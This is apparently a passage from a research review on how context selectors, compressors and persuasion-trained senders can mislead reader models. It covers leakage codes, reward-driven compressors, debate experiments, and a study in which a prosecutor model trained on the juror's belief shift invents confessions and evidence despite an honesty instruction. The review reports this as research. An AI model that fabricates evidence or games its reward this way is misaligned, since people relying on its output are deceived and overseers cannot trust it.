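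Chang and colleagues remove the incentive with a rival selector instead. One selector works on texts that belong to a class, the rival works on texts that don't, and both are trained to make a third network classify their text as belonging. The rival can also select a comma, because almost every text contains one, so the comma stops being a useful signal. If the class is positive reviews, the rival often can't select "thick lacing", because fewer negative reviews contain the phrase. Their proof that this method selects real evidence assumes that words occur independently, which is not true of ordinary text.

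### Testing with a reader that never learned the code

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) used an existing method, L2X, to train a selector and a reader on images of handwritten digits, and let the selector pass on only one of the 784 pixels. The reader named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. Although one pixel's brightness isn't enough to identify a digit, its position can be if the selector recognises the digit and then picks a pixel from a place that stands for it. They prove that the shared objective rewards this kind of selection. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and each selected feature adds a penalty, the best solution selects at most one feature.

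Their test, EVAL-X, uses a new reader trained on random selections, which keep each feature with probability 1/2 whatever the image contains. Random selections give no hint of the class, so this reader can learn only from the features themselves. The tester then gives it the trained selector's choices. When it was given the single pixels L2X selected, its accuracy was 11.4%, about chance for ten digits. Two other jointly trained methods had about 93% accuracy with their own readers, but 50% and 57% with the new one. Training the new reader on the selector's own choices could hide the problem, because that reader would learn the code too.

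EVAL-X is less reliable when selections are very small, because its reader trains on images with about half their pixels and almost never on images with just one. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the unfamiliar input. But this doesn't explain L2X's 96% accuracy, which no reader could reach from the brightness of one pixel.

Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, which trains the selector with this kind of reader from the start. On the digits, REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own reader and 86.7% under EVAL-X. They tried all four methods on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The three jointly trained methods did well with their own readers but scored only 52% to 54% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 of these X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best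 method had 2.29.

### The condition for no leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a general definition of the problem. A selector has no label leakage if

p(y | selected values) = p(y | selected values, and this selector chose them).

Knowing who made the selection must not change the probability of any label y. Feature leakage occurs when that knowledge changes the probability of the values left out. A selector provably avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values it contains, and not on the label or on anything left out.

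In their example, the selector sees two independent numbers, each 0 or 1, and the reader has to give their sum. The selector shows the first number if both are 1, the second if they differ, and nothing if both are 0. The reader is always right, although it sees fewer than one number on average and an honest selection would have to show both.

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested existing methods on a small problem with ten binary features, for which they could closely approximate the best accuracy possible without leakage. L2X, REAL-X and two other methods beat that limit, so all four leak. REAL-X leaks even though its reader never trained on the selector's choices.

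The example of the ten test reports suggests how this can happen. REAL-X's reader treats every selection as random, as the naive reader did with the reports. If the selector has concluded that the product is good, it can show three favourable reports and raise the reader's confidence that the product is good to 93%. Each report is real evidence, but the choice of reports also conveys the selector's conclusion. Training on random selections therefore keeps the reader from learning a private code, but the reader can still be swayed by one-sided evidence.

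By this standard, nearly every useful passage selector leaks, because it compares the candidates and keeps the best, so its choice also depends on the passages it leaves out. Leakage is not always harmful. In Grossman's model, for example, buyers learn from a missing label because they know how sellers behave. Leakage becomes a problem when the reader doesn't know how the passages were chosen, or when someone treats the selected text as the whole reason for the answer.

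Oosterhuis and colleagues propose SUWR, a method without leakage. It selects features in steps, bases each step only on the features it has already selected, and never removes one. It has no features to go on at the first step, so its first choice must be the same for every input. They show that any method without leakage has this limitation if the selector may pass on only one feature and every combination of feature values is possible. SUWR was more accurate than REAL-X on images of digits and clothes, but the images were small, and SUWR must rerun its selection model at every step.

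A document searcher could meet the same condition by choosing what to open based on the question and the passages it has already opened, then handing over everything it opened. The reader would then also have to read the documents that turned out not to help, which would lose much of the saving that selection is meant to provide. The searcher in s3 instead passes on only some of the documents it reads.

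### What remains possible with a frozen reader

A frozen reader can't learn that a comma means no, so if a selector began to send commas to signal no, the reader's answers would not improve and training would not reinforce the habit. But the selector can still use associations the reader already has. Suppose the question is whether a conference took place in Paris or Lyon, and the selector, which has identified Lyon as the answer, passes on a paragraph about Lyon's trams. The paragraph contains no evidence about the conference, but a reader that treats its context as relevant may well answer Lyon.

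Developers can check whether a selector relies on one reader's quirks by trying a second reader, as Jiang and colleagues did with s3. This test can't rule out reliance on associations that many models share, and the tram paragraph could work on most models. It also can't rule out a selector that writes down the answer, since any competent reader can copy it.

### A compressor rewarded for exact matches

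Compressors that write their own summaries don't need a code to pass on the answer. In *Less Is More*, Cui, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter compressor, CORE-RAG, to condense retrieved documents into two sentences for a frozen 14-billion-parameter reader. They first trained it to imitate summaries by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, keeping only those that improved the reader's score. Where DeepSeek-V3's summary made the reader get a question wrong that it could otherwise answer correctly, they used an empty summary as the target.

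The reinforcement learning that followed compared five summaries per question, much as MemComposer's training compared lists of memories. The reward was

r = EM + α × F1.

The reward is EM plus α times F1. EM, for exact match, is 1 if the reader's answer is identical to the expected one and 0 otherwise. F1 measures the overlap in words between the two answers, and α sets its weight. If the expected answer is "1973" and α is 0.5, the answer "1973" gets a reward of 1.5. "Early 1973" has an F1 of 2/3 and gets 0.33, and "December 1972" gets 0. The reward does not depend on whether the summary is accurate or contains any evidence.

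CORE-RAG's summaries beat the full documents by this measure. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the reader matched the expected answer 41.0% of the time with summaries of about 46 tokens (word pieces), compared with 38.0% with the five full documents, which came to 712 tokens. With summaries produced without the reinforcement learning, it matched 34.2% of the time.

Part of the gain seems to come from the form of the answers. With DeepSeek-V3's summaries, the reader had almost the same F1 on this dataset (50.39, against 50.40 with CORE-RAG) but matched the expected answer exactly only 37.7% of the time. The trained compressor therefore got the reader to phrase its answer as expected more often, but did not improve the overlap in words.

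One published example is the question of when the United States stopped drafting men for the Vietnam War. Three compressors summarised the same documents, and their summaries gave the date as "late 1972", "December 1972" and "1973". The reader repeated each summary's date. CORE-RAG's date, "1973", was correct, and one of the documents supported it. But according to the second sentence of its summary, the draft system added priority numbers later, whereas the same document describes a drawing for those numbers in February 1972. The reward could not penalise this error, because the reader still answered "1973".

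In this example, the compressor answers the question from real evidence, which is what most users would want. It is more worrying if a compressor writes an answer the documents don't support, because it remembers the answer from training or has guessed it. Cui and colleagues measured the reader's answers and the length of the summaries, which wouldn't show how often that happens. The compressor also worked with a second reader, Llama 3.1 8B, but a summary containing only the answer would work just as well with a new reader. A more direct test would replace the answer in the documents with a false one and check which of the two appears in the summary.

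The same ambiguity arises without reinforcement learning. In *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-Flash answered 72.6% of questions about long documents correctly when it read the documents themselves, and 93.0% when it read only a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 3% as long. Claude had seen the question but not the expected answer. It may have organised the evidence well, or it may have solved the problem and written down the result, and the reader's score would look the same either way. Xia and colleagues trained their own model with a reward that also scores the quoted evidence and the summary against references.

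### Evidence that disappears while the answer stays the same

Developers often test a compressor by checking whether the reader gives the same answer before and after compression. Lei and Liu (2026) show in *SELD* that this test is weak because it misses what they call silent evidence loss, where compression removes the evidence for an answer but the reader still gives it. For example, if a compressor drops the sentence "Drive on the right" from a travel guide, a reader may still answer "the right" because that is its default.

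A reader model often gives the same answer without the key evidence. In their development data, Lei and Liu deleted a key sentence and, separately, an equally long sentence that was not evidence. In 63% to 78% of these pairs, neither deletion changed the reader's answer. They also tested MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts. Of the questions a reader answered correctly from the full context, it gave the same correct answer to about one in five from a context that the dataset labels as unanswerable.

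Their detector, also called SELD, compares everything the reader might have answered. Before a model writes the first token of its answer, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. SELD takes the logarithms of these probabilities with the original context and with the compressed one, and computes

SELD = 1 − r,

where r is the correlation between the two lists. A high score means that the reader's preferences among possible answers have changed, even if its first choice has not.

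In the main test, a detector passed if it gave a higher score to deleting a key sentence than to deleting an equally long sentence from the same paragraph. When neither deletion changed the answer, SELD passed 82.7% of the time. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, passed 70.3% of the time. The drop in the original answer's probability passed 53.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. SELD did just as well after Lei and Liu removed the 1,000 most likely tokens. Much of the effect of losing evidence is therefore on the probabilities of answers the reader would almost never give.

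SELD needs the original context and the reader's full set of probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Its scores need calibration before they can be compared across questions. The main tests used readers of up to 14 billion parameters and compressors that delete words or sentences, so they don't show whether SELD would detect a compressor that rewrites the text and adds the answer.

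### Checking the compressed text directly

The alternative is to leave the reader out of the test. *KEEP-BENCH* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the facts that each question requires and has a language model check whether the compressed text contains every one. The model's decisions matched people's on 93% of a sample. The benchmark's 4,102 cases include questions with two valid interpretations, questions that depend on a fact that holds only under a stated condition, and questions with several valid answers, at least one of which is covered in only one sentence of the source.

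The best of the 17 compressors, Gemma 4 31B, kept all the required facts in 66.8% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 61.6%. All four specialised compressors scored below 10%. The test did not include the largest commercial models. The source texts averaged only about 3,100 tokens, far less than these models can take in. Length limits account for some of the losses. On questions with two interpretations, Gemma's score rose from 33.3% at half the standard length to 71.4% at double the standard length.

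A compressor can't pass this test by just stating the answer. One question asks how many seats a fictional party holds in the body to which the prime minister of Virelia is responsible. The question could refer to either of two countries, so the correct answers are 175 and 210. A summary of only those two numbers would let a reader give both answers, but it would fail because it leaves out which body each prime minister is responsible to and which number belongs to which body.

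Man and colleagues also measured how much such losses affect a reader's answers. They had GPT-5.2 answer 200 questions, each with two interpretations, from three versions of the source text. It gave both correct answers 94.0% of the time from the original, 96.0% from a compression that kept all the required facts, and 11.5% from a compression missing at least one. The gap is not an estimate of the damage in ordinary use, because they chose only questions for which at least one compressor had kept every required fact, and the two compressions of a text could come from different compressors.

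Man and colleagues' readers failed when evidence was missing, while Lei and Liu's often gave the same answer without it. The questions probably explain much of the difference. Man and colleagues used invented countries and parties, which a model can't have learned about in training, and required two answers at once. Lei and Liu asked about the real world, where a model can often rely on memory or a good guess. So when the reader can't already know the answer, accuracy is a better guide to whether the evidence survived. Even then, a compressor can score well by writing the answer into the summary.

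## Experiments with selectors that may only quote

A selector that can only quote can't write the answer into the context. Experiments with such selectors therefore show how much the choice of text alone can influence a reader's answer, and whether it leads readers to true answers more easily than to false ones.

### Sentences chosen for an assigned answer

The most direct experiment is still that of Perez and colleagues (2019), who used RACE and DREAM, two sets of reading exams for Chinese students learning English. Each question comes with a passage and four possible answers in RACE, or three in DREAM. Teachers wrote the wrong answers to be plausible, so the passage often contains something that seems to support them.

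They first trained a reader to answer the questions from full passages. Each possible answer then got its own selector, whose task was to find the sentences E that maximise

p(i | E, Q, A).

This is the probability that the reader gives the assigned answer, i, when it sees only E instead of the whole passage. Q is the question and A is the list of possible answers. Checking every combination of sentences would take too long, so the selector adds one sentence at a time, always choosing the one that gives the highest probability. The objective doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the selectors needed no answer key.

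The experiments used two kinds of selector. A search selector tries every sentence on the reader before it chooses. A learned selector has learned to predict from the text how the reader would respond to each sentence, so it can choose without running the reader. The main reader was a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, which answered 65.4% of RACE questions correctly when given the full passage.

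Perez and colleagues then replaced the reader model with people. For 100 questions from each set, people saw the question, the possible answers and one sentence that a selector had chosen to support one of those answers. The table shows how often they picked the selector's answer. The last column gives the share of those picks that were correct, calculated from the other two columns and the fact that one assigned answer in four was right in RACE and one in three in DREAM.

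| Sentence shown | Picked when right | Picked when wrong | Correct, if picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE: none | 52.5% | 15.8% | 53% |
| RACE: search selector | 68.4% | 28.4% | 45% |
| RACE: learned selector | 74.6% | 31.1% | 44% |
| RACE: people's choice | 75.1% | 30.4% | 45% |
| DREAM: none | 43.3% | 28.4% | 43% |
| DREAM: search selector | 82.5% | 34.6% | 54% |
| DREAM: learned selector | 77.3% | 36.3% | 52% |
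| DREAM: people's choice | 84.9% | 33.5% | 56% |

On RACE, the learned selector's sentences raised both figures, by 22 percentage points for the right answer and 15 for a wrong one. Because the right answer started much higher, the gains were almost equal when measured in odds, a factor of 2.7 for right answers and 2.4 for wrong ones. A single sentence quoted from the passage doubled the share of people who picked a wrong answer.

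As a result, a person's agreement with the selector was weaker evidence that an answer was correct than their unaided opinion. Answers that people accepted after reading the learned selector's sentence were correct 44% of the time, compared with 53% for answers they picked without a sentence. Disagreement became more informative, since answers that people rejected despite the sentence were correct 11% of the time, compared with 16% without one.

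The result was better on DREAM, where the same kind of selector multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.5 and of a wrong one by only 1.4, so agreement became more reliable. One selector that only matched words raised the share picking a right answer to 75.6% and lowered the share picking a wrong one from 28.4% to 24.5%. DREAM's passages are short conversations, which probably contain less that could support a wrong answer.

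The protection the truth gets therefore depends heavily on the collection. On RACE, sentences chosen by people had much the same effect as those chosen by the learned selector, so the problem is one-sided quoting rather than a peculiarity of these models. A RACE passage has about 18 sentences, while a selector that can search the web has far more material for almost any answer. I would expect wrong answers to gain more from quoting there, though this experiment can't show it.

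### Why direct search convinced fewer people

The search selector had the advantage with the model it searched, since it could test every sentence before choosing. Each selector was most convincing to the reader it had targeted. But people on RACE picked the assigned answer more often with the learned selector's sentences (42.0% of the time) than with the search selector's (38.4%), although both selectors had targeted the same version of BERT.

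Perez and colleagues suggest that search sometimes finds a sentence that influences the model's answer for reasons that wouldn't influence a person's. In one RACE question about a former name of Yueyang Tower, the correct answer is South Tower. Search selectors also found sentences that made the reader model answer "Xianmei Tower" or "Sanzui Tower", although those names belong to pavilions in the passage and the chosen sentences weren't evidence for either answer.

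A learned selector has trouble predicting such quirks from the text. Its predictions were most accurate for sentences that strongly influenced the reader, and these sentences also tended to convince people. They worked on other models too, which picked the assigned answer more than 46% of the time, compared with 25% without evidence. On DREAM, which had a fourteenth as much training data, learned and search selectors were about equally convincing to people.

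Selectors trained by reinforcement learning, such as the searcher in s3, probably behave more like the learned selector, because they get feedback from the reader during training but choose without it afterwards. A system that tries several contexts on its reader for every question and keeps the highest-scoring one is searching, so it is more likely to find text that works only on that reader.

### Quotations for both sides

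Perez and colleagues also let the selectors compete. The selector for each possible answer added a sentence to a shared context, and people answered from the combined sentences. With about a fifth of the text, people kept about 90% of their accuracy on both RACE and DREAM. On RACE, they got 73.2% right from an average of 3.3 sentences, compared with 82.3% from the full passage. On DREAM, they got 83.8% right from 2.4 sentences, compared with 93.0%.

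Competition may contribute little to these results. Choosing the sentences most similar to the question scored 69.7% on RACE and 79.1% on DREAM. The best of eight competing methods on each set scored 73.2% and 83.8%, but with 100 questions a lead of four or five points could be luck. Three of the eight methods did worse than question similarity on RACE, and five did worse on DREAM. The best results on RACE came from selectors that only matched words.

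The gain was clearer for a weak reader. A model trained only on short passages correctly answered 44.1% of questions about long passages when it read the full text, and 50.2% when it read only sentences that competing selectors had chosen. It scored 44.7% with randomly chosen sentences, so shortening the text doesn't explain the gain.

Research on debate uses a stricter form of competition. Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems by having two of them argue opposite sides before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested it on images of handwritten digits in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two players saw the whole image, and one claimed the true digit while the other claimed a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel of the drawn digit, and could choose which pixel to reveal but could not fake it. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the revealed pixels and decided which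 of the two digits was more likely.

With six random pixels, the judge named the correct digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. To win on an image, the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies, each in a separate game. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

Much of this success depended on the liar having to name its digit at the start. In another version, the liar won whenever the judge picked any wrong digit, so it could change its target during the game. The honest player then won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Like the first liar, a shop that wants a selector to promote its product is tied to one claim, but someone who only wants to keep the reader from the truth can support whichever wrong answer is easiest to defend.

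The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The honest player therefore couldn't refute a false claim of an 8 by pointing to an empty spot where an 8 would have a line. Quoting text has a similar weakness when the decisive fact is that something is missing, because there may be no passage that mentions its absence.

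They trained the judge on random pixels beforehand and kept it fixed during the games. They argue that training it together with the players would have been a poor test, because such training requires the true answer and debate is supposed to work without knowing it. Joint training could also have led to a selection code, as it did when L2X selected single pixels.

Quotations for both sides also helped when people judged answers to questions about stories, but adding written arguments did not help further. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and chose one to three short quotations. The bonus for convincing a judge of a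 wrong answer was five times the bonus for convincing a judge of the right one. The judges then had 90 seconds with the story.

In the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% when they also had both sides' quotations, and 71.7% when they had the quotations and the arguments. The three conditions ranked the same way on the other questions. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to that place in the story, so the quotations may have helped partly by showing judges where to look. A reader in a retrieval system usually can't look up the text around a passage.

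The number of quotations also mattered, largely regardless of their content. An option gained 2.8 percentage points for each additional quotation in its favour, or 4.2 when the judges also saw arguments. The experiments on illusory patterns showed a similar effect in language models, so making a selector quote both sides wouldn't be enough if it could still decide how many passages each side gets.

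Judges did no better when the writers could reply to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues found that judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone, 72.8% with arguments as well, and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Debate has done better when the judge depends on it more. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that researchers who used questions from the same collection in 2023 found that debate did help. They credited longer debates, judges who couldn't read the story at all, and the judges' freedom to ask questions. But when a weak judge model has the same information as the debaters, debate does not significantly outperform asking the judge directly, according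 to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

### Whether readers need the same passages

A selection that fails with a second reader may have relied on the first one's quirks, but a good passage can fail too, for reasons unrelated to its quality. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how useful a passage d is to a particular reader L on a question q as

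u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅)),

where Acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ∅ means that the reader gets no passage. They collected the passages with positive scores for each of four small models and then exchanged the collections. On Natural Questions, Qwen3 8B was right 74.6% of the time with its own passages and 55.0% with those that had helped Llama 3.1 8B.

The definition probably accounts for part of this gap. If a reader can already answer a question, no passage can improve its score, so its collection for that question is empty. Llama could answer 36% of these questions without help, so Qwen presumably received nothing from Llama's collection for those questions, even if it couldn't answer them without a passage.

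When Zhang and colleagues instead asked each model which passages were useful, the selections transferred well. Qwen3 8B scored between 57.4% and 58.6% on Natural Questions, whichever of the four models chose the passages. Llama did better with other models' choices than with its own, scoring 41.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA with Qwen3 32B's choices and 36.4% with its own. A selector that judges usefulness in general therefore seems to transfer better than one fitted to a single reader's successes.

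Models differ in which passages help them, and not only because they already know different things. On two of the datasets, only about half of the passages that people had marked as good evidence helped a given model. Those that did help tended to be more predictable to the model, which suggests they were easier for it to process. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which choosing passages to suit one model may improve its answers but make the selection less useful to others.

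Zhou (2026), in *Preference Is Not Intervention*, compared nine readers, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 100 questions with eight documents each. Zhou removed one document at a time to see whether that document had improved or worsened each reader's answer, then compared the readers in pairs. When a document affected at least one reader in a pair, it affected only one 72% of the time. When it affected both, it helped one and harmed the other in a third of cases. Some of these reversals may be trivial, because the score measures word overlap and can change when a reader words its answer differently.

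On average, each reader's own best documents gave an F1 only 0.031 higher than those chosen for the other readers. The larger problem is predicting which documents will do harm. Zhou repeatedly split the questions in half and checked whether the same pairs of readers resembled each other in both halves. The similarity in how readers ranked documents was fairly consistent between halves, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.83 across four datasets.

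Two readers agreed much less consistently on whether a document was helpful or harmful. The correlation was 0.14 on one set of open questions and 0.35 on another. In the second set, it was about 0.10 for misleading documents and 0.33 for supporting ones. On claims that readers had to judge true or false, it was 0.75.

If a misleading passage doesn't fool one reader on an open question, a developer learns little about whether it would fool another. Testing on a similar reader may not solve this. In a trial with 50 questions, the similarity between two readers did not predict how well documents chosen for one would work for the other.

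### Mistakes that readers share

Transfer is an even weaker sign of truth when many readers make the same mistake. In *WORTH Benchmark*, Zou and Xu (2026) gave models original murder mysteries written to mislead, and asked them to select the most important clues and name everyone involved. No one had trained these models to persuade a reader. In the second story, the models could choose up to 20 of 134 sentences. They chose one sentence that cast suspicion on a character in 25 of the 37 usable runs, but never chose the sentence next to it, which gave an alibi.

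This could be a serious problem for passage selectors, because a model that looks only for incriminating evidence would produce one-sided contexts even if it had no preferred answer. But the result comes from a single pair of sentences and has other possible explanations. The alibi held only "most of the time", and the instructions asked for sentences about motives, methods and the identity of those involved, which may have led the models to choose incriminating ones. The first story showed a similar pattern. Two sentences that cleared suspects appeared in none of its 30 runs, while one about a guilty character arranging part of the crime appeared in 22.

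The models also agreed on who was guilty. In the second story, 31 of the 37 runs named the same three people, and all eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so at least once. According to the answer key, all three were wrong, so anyone who took the models' agreement as confirmation would have been misled.

That figure probably overstates the shared error. The story also recounts an earlier death, and the question didn't specify which death it meant. Two of the three people were correct answers in the first story, which was about that earlier death. The third was the main false suspect, and the ambiguity makes it harder to explain why the models named him. Zou and Xu have not yet compared the models with human players, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

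The results of Perez and colleagues support the same point, using questions that each have a known right answer. On RACE, people found the learned selector's sentences more convincing than the search selector's, for wrong answers as well as right ones. Removing one model's quirks made the selections better at supporting both right and wrong answers.

Testing a selector on several readers is most useful when some of the answers it has to support are wrong. If its passages increase only one reader's support for a wrong answer, the selector has probably found a weakness in that reader. If they increase every reader's support, the passages are misleading in a way that adding more readers of the same kind won't reveal.

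## Experiments with senders that write their own text

A sender that writes its own text can make up evidence, unlike a selector that can only quote. Several groups have trained such senders by rewarding them for changing a reader's beliefs. The most detailed of these experiments is in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model to act as a prosecutor and persuade a second model, the juror, to convict.

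### A prosecutor rewarded for the juror's belief

The cases come from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, for the years 1674 to 1913. Each has a fixed list of evidence, which the prosecutor sees in full. The juror sees only a description of the case and whatever the prosecutor writes. A game has three rounds, and after each one the juror replies and gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's reward is

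r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f,

where μ₀ is the juror's belief at the start, μ₃ is its belief after the third round, and f is a score for keeping to the required format. The reward doesn't depend on whether the defendant was guilty or on whether the prosecutor's statements match the evidence. Conviction is always the designated answer.

The prosecutors were two small models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, and the juror was a frozen Qwen3.5 35B. Wei and colleagues used a neutral version of the juror, which started at 50%, and a stubborn version, which started at 10% and was instructed to demand overwhelming, corroborated evidence. They trained the prosecutors on 1,121 cases and tested them on 100 others.

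With the stubborn juror, training raised the 4B prosecutor's average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86, and the 8B prosecutor's from 0.37 to 0.86. After training, the juror's average belief in guilt rose from 10% to 96% during a trial. If the 10% had been accurate and the juror had known the prosecutor's rule, its average belief would have stayed at 10%. But the juror was only instructed to start at 10%, and the evidence in many of these trials may be strong, so some of the rise could be justified. Still, with an average so close to certainty, the juror's belief can hardly differ between strong cases and weak ones.

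The trained prosecutors also invented much more evidence. With the stubborn juror, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Wei and colleagues counted only specific facts missing from the evidence list, such as a named witness, a document or a date, and excluded far-fetched inferences from real evidence. By the end of training, nearly every game with the stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of games with the neutral juror.

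One case concerns two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In the first round, the trained 4B prosecutor mostly used real evidence, including a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed. The juror moved to 45%, and its explanation cited the lack of an eyewitness or a confession. In the second round, the prosecutor in effect used that explanation as a guide to what to invent. It presented a handwritten confession by one defendant and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the trial took place no later than 1913, before surveillance video existed.

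The prompts contributed to this result. The prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present", but training overrode this. The juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it revealed was "always true". In fact, the prosecutor could say anything. A juror who has been assured that the evidence is true is right to find a written confession convincing. The experiment shows that a prosecutor can learn through training to exploit misplaced trust, but it doesn't show how gullible the juror would have been without that assurance.

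After training on the trials, both prosecutor models also fabricated substantially more claims in two kinds of conversation they had not trained on. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient.

### Which strategies went with larger shifts

Wei and colleagues sorted the prosecutors' arguments into 42 strategies and classed 11 as misaligned. Some distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence or misquoting a real item. Others put pressure on the juror, for example by telling it what probability it should now hold. Training on belief shift alone raised the number of different misaligned strategies per game by more than 25%.

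To see whether the reward favoured these strategies, they analysed 8,800 games with the stubborn juror. Some cases are easier to win than others, and some prompts and models produce more persuasive arguments whatever the strategy. They therefore adjusted the juror's final belief in each game i:

ỹᵢ = yᵢ − α − β.

Here yᵢ is the final belief, α is the typical effect of that prompt and model, and β is the typical effect of that case. They made the same adjustment to a variable that is 1 if the game contains a given strategy and 0 if it doesn't, and measured the correlation between the adjusted belief and the adjusted variable.

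Misrepresenting evidence, dictating the juror's belief and inventing evidence were among the strategies that correlated most strongly with higher final beliefs. Some legitimate strategies, including logical argument, also had positive correlations, so the reward neither favours misconduct as such nor discourages it. Training may have led to invented evidence because a prosecutor can make up a confession in every case, while a logical argument needs suitable evidence. The correlations don't prove that the strategies caused the shifts, since a longer argument, for example, could contain more strategies and also be more convincing.

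The language model that played the juror also identified the strategies. Human annotators checked its judgments on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. Those games came from untrained prosecutors and from prosecutors trained with a penalty for misconduct, so the check did not cover prosecutors trained on belief shift alone. This omission probably matters little, because the fabrications in the published examples from those prosecutors are so blatant.

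### Did the prosecutor know it was inventing?

A prosecutor might invent evidence knowingly, or it might fail to notice that a claim has no basis in the list. Wei and colleagues call the first deception and the second hallucination. To tell the two apart, they collected fabricated claims from before, halfway through and after training, and asked the prosecutors whether each claim was a true fact about the case. In one version, the prosecutor saw only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, the judge interrupted the trial to ask the question and required a truthful answer.

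Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise than early ones, so they had become more blatant. But given the same claims, later versions of the model accepted more of them as true. All versions accepted more claims during the trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is hallucination and that training made the models worse at recognising it.

The test outside the trial supports this conclusion better than the one inside it, because a prosecutor that tells the judge an invented claim is true may believe it or may still be deceiving. The distinction doesn't affect the juror, which reads the same text either way. It does affect which remedy to choose, since teaching a model to recognise fabrications can help only if failing to recognise them causes the problem.

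### Remedies that wore off, worked at a price or hardly worked

The simplest remedy was a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and prohibited the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this lowered the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model. Wei and colleagues then trained the models to imitate 614 games free of misaligned strategies. The reductions for the 4B and 8B models were 19.2% and 27.2% with the models' own games, and 45.1% and 16.4% with games by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

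These improvements faded once the models trained on belief shift. All of them returned to misaligned strategies, though those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini did so somewhat less than the others. In some games, the prosecutor correctly listed in its written reasoning what the prompt prohibited, then did those things in its argument.

Changing the reward had a more lasting effect. The new reward subtracts a penalty for each misaligned strategy:

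r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f − 0.3 Σ xₖ,

where xₖ is 1 if the auditing model finds strategy k anywhere in the game and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares the results. The first row starts from the plain prompt and the other two from the prompt with the prohibitions, so the comparison between them is only rough.

| Reward and preparation | Change in misaligned strategies (4B, 8B) | Change in belief shift (4B, 8B) |
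|---|---|---|
| Belief shift only, 100 steps | More than +25% for both | +76%, +132% |
| With penalty, 200 steps | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| With penalty after imitating GPT-5.4-mini, 200 steps | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

The penalty cut misaligned strategies by more than half, but the prosecutors also gained much less persuasive power. With the best combination, these small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The pattern was similar when a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the juror.

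Pressure on the juror fell more than distortion of the facts did. This may be partly because of how the penalty counts offences. An invented confession carries a penalty of 0.3, so the prosecutor still gains if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. The penalty also applies once per strategy, not once per claim, so a prosecutor that has invented one document can invent five more in the same game without further penalty. Penalizing each fabricated claim would remove that exemption, but Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

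The last remedy was to train the prosecutor to detect fabrications while it learned to persuade. The training examples included invented claims, real evidence, real evidence with one detail changed, and real evidence reworded without changing its meaning. These variations prevented the model from relying on length or style. Detection became almost perfect, yet the number of misaligned strategies per game hardly changed. The reward still favoured fabrication, so being able to recognise it gave the model no additional reason to stop. Penalties reduced misaligned strategies but did not make the models much better at detecting fabrications.

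Wei and colleagues got similar results with a 14-billion-parameter prosecutor but trained nothing larger. They cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, used misaligned strategies to get lower prices from suppliers. This suggests that capability alone doesn't remove the problem, although it is little evidence of how training on belief shift would affect such a model.

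### A small sender trained on the persuasion model

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had already trained a sender in a setting based on the theory of Kamenica and Gentzkow. Their sender argues for a contentious claim, taken from debating websites and similar collections. The receiver then chooses one of seven stances, from 1 for strongly oppose to 7 for strongly support. The reward is

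r = v(a, ω) − v̂(μ₀),

where v(a, ω) is the sender's payoff from the receiver's stance a in state ω, and v̂(μ₀) is the payoff it could expect without sending a message. In these tests v depended only on the stance, so the sender earned the same for support whether or not the claim was true.

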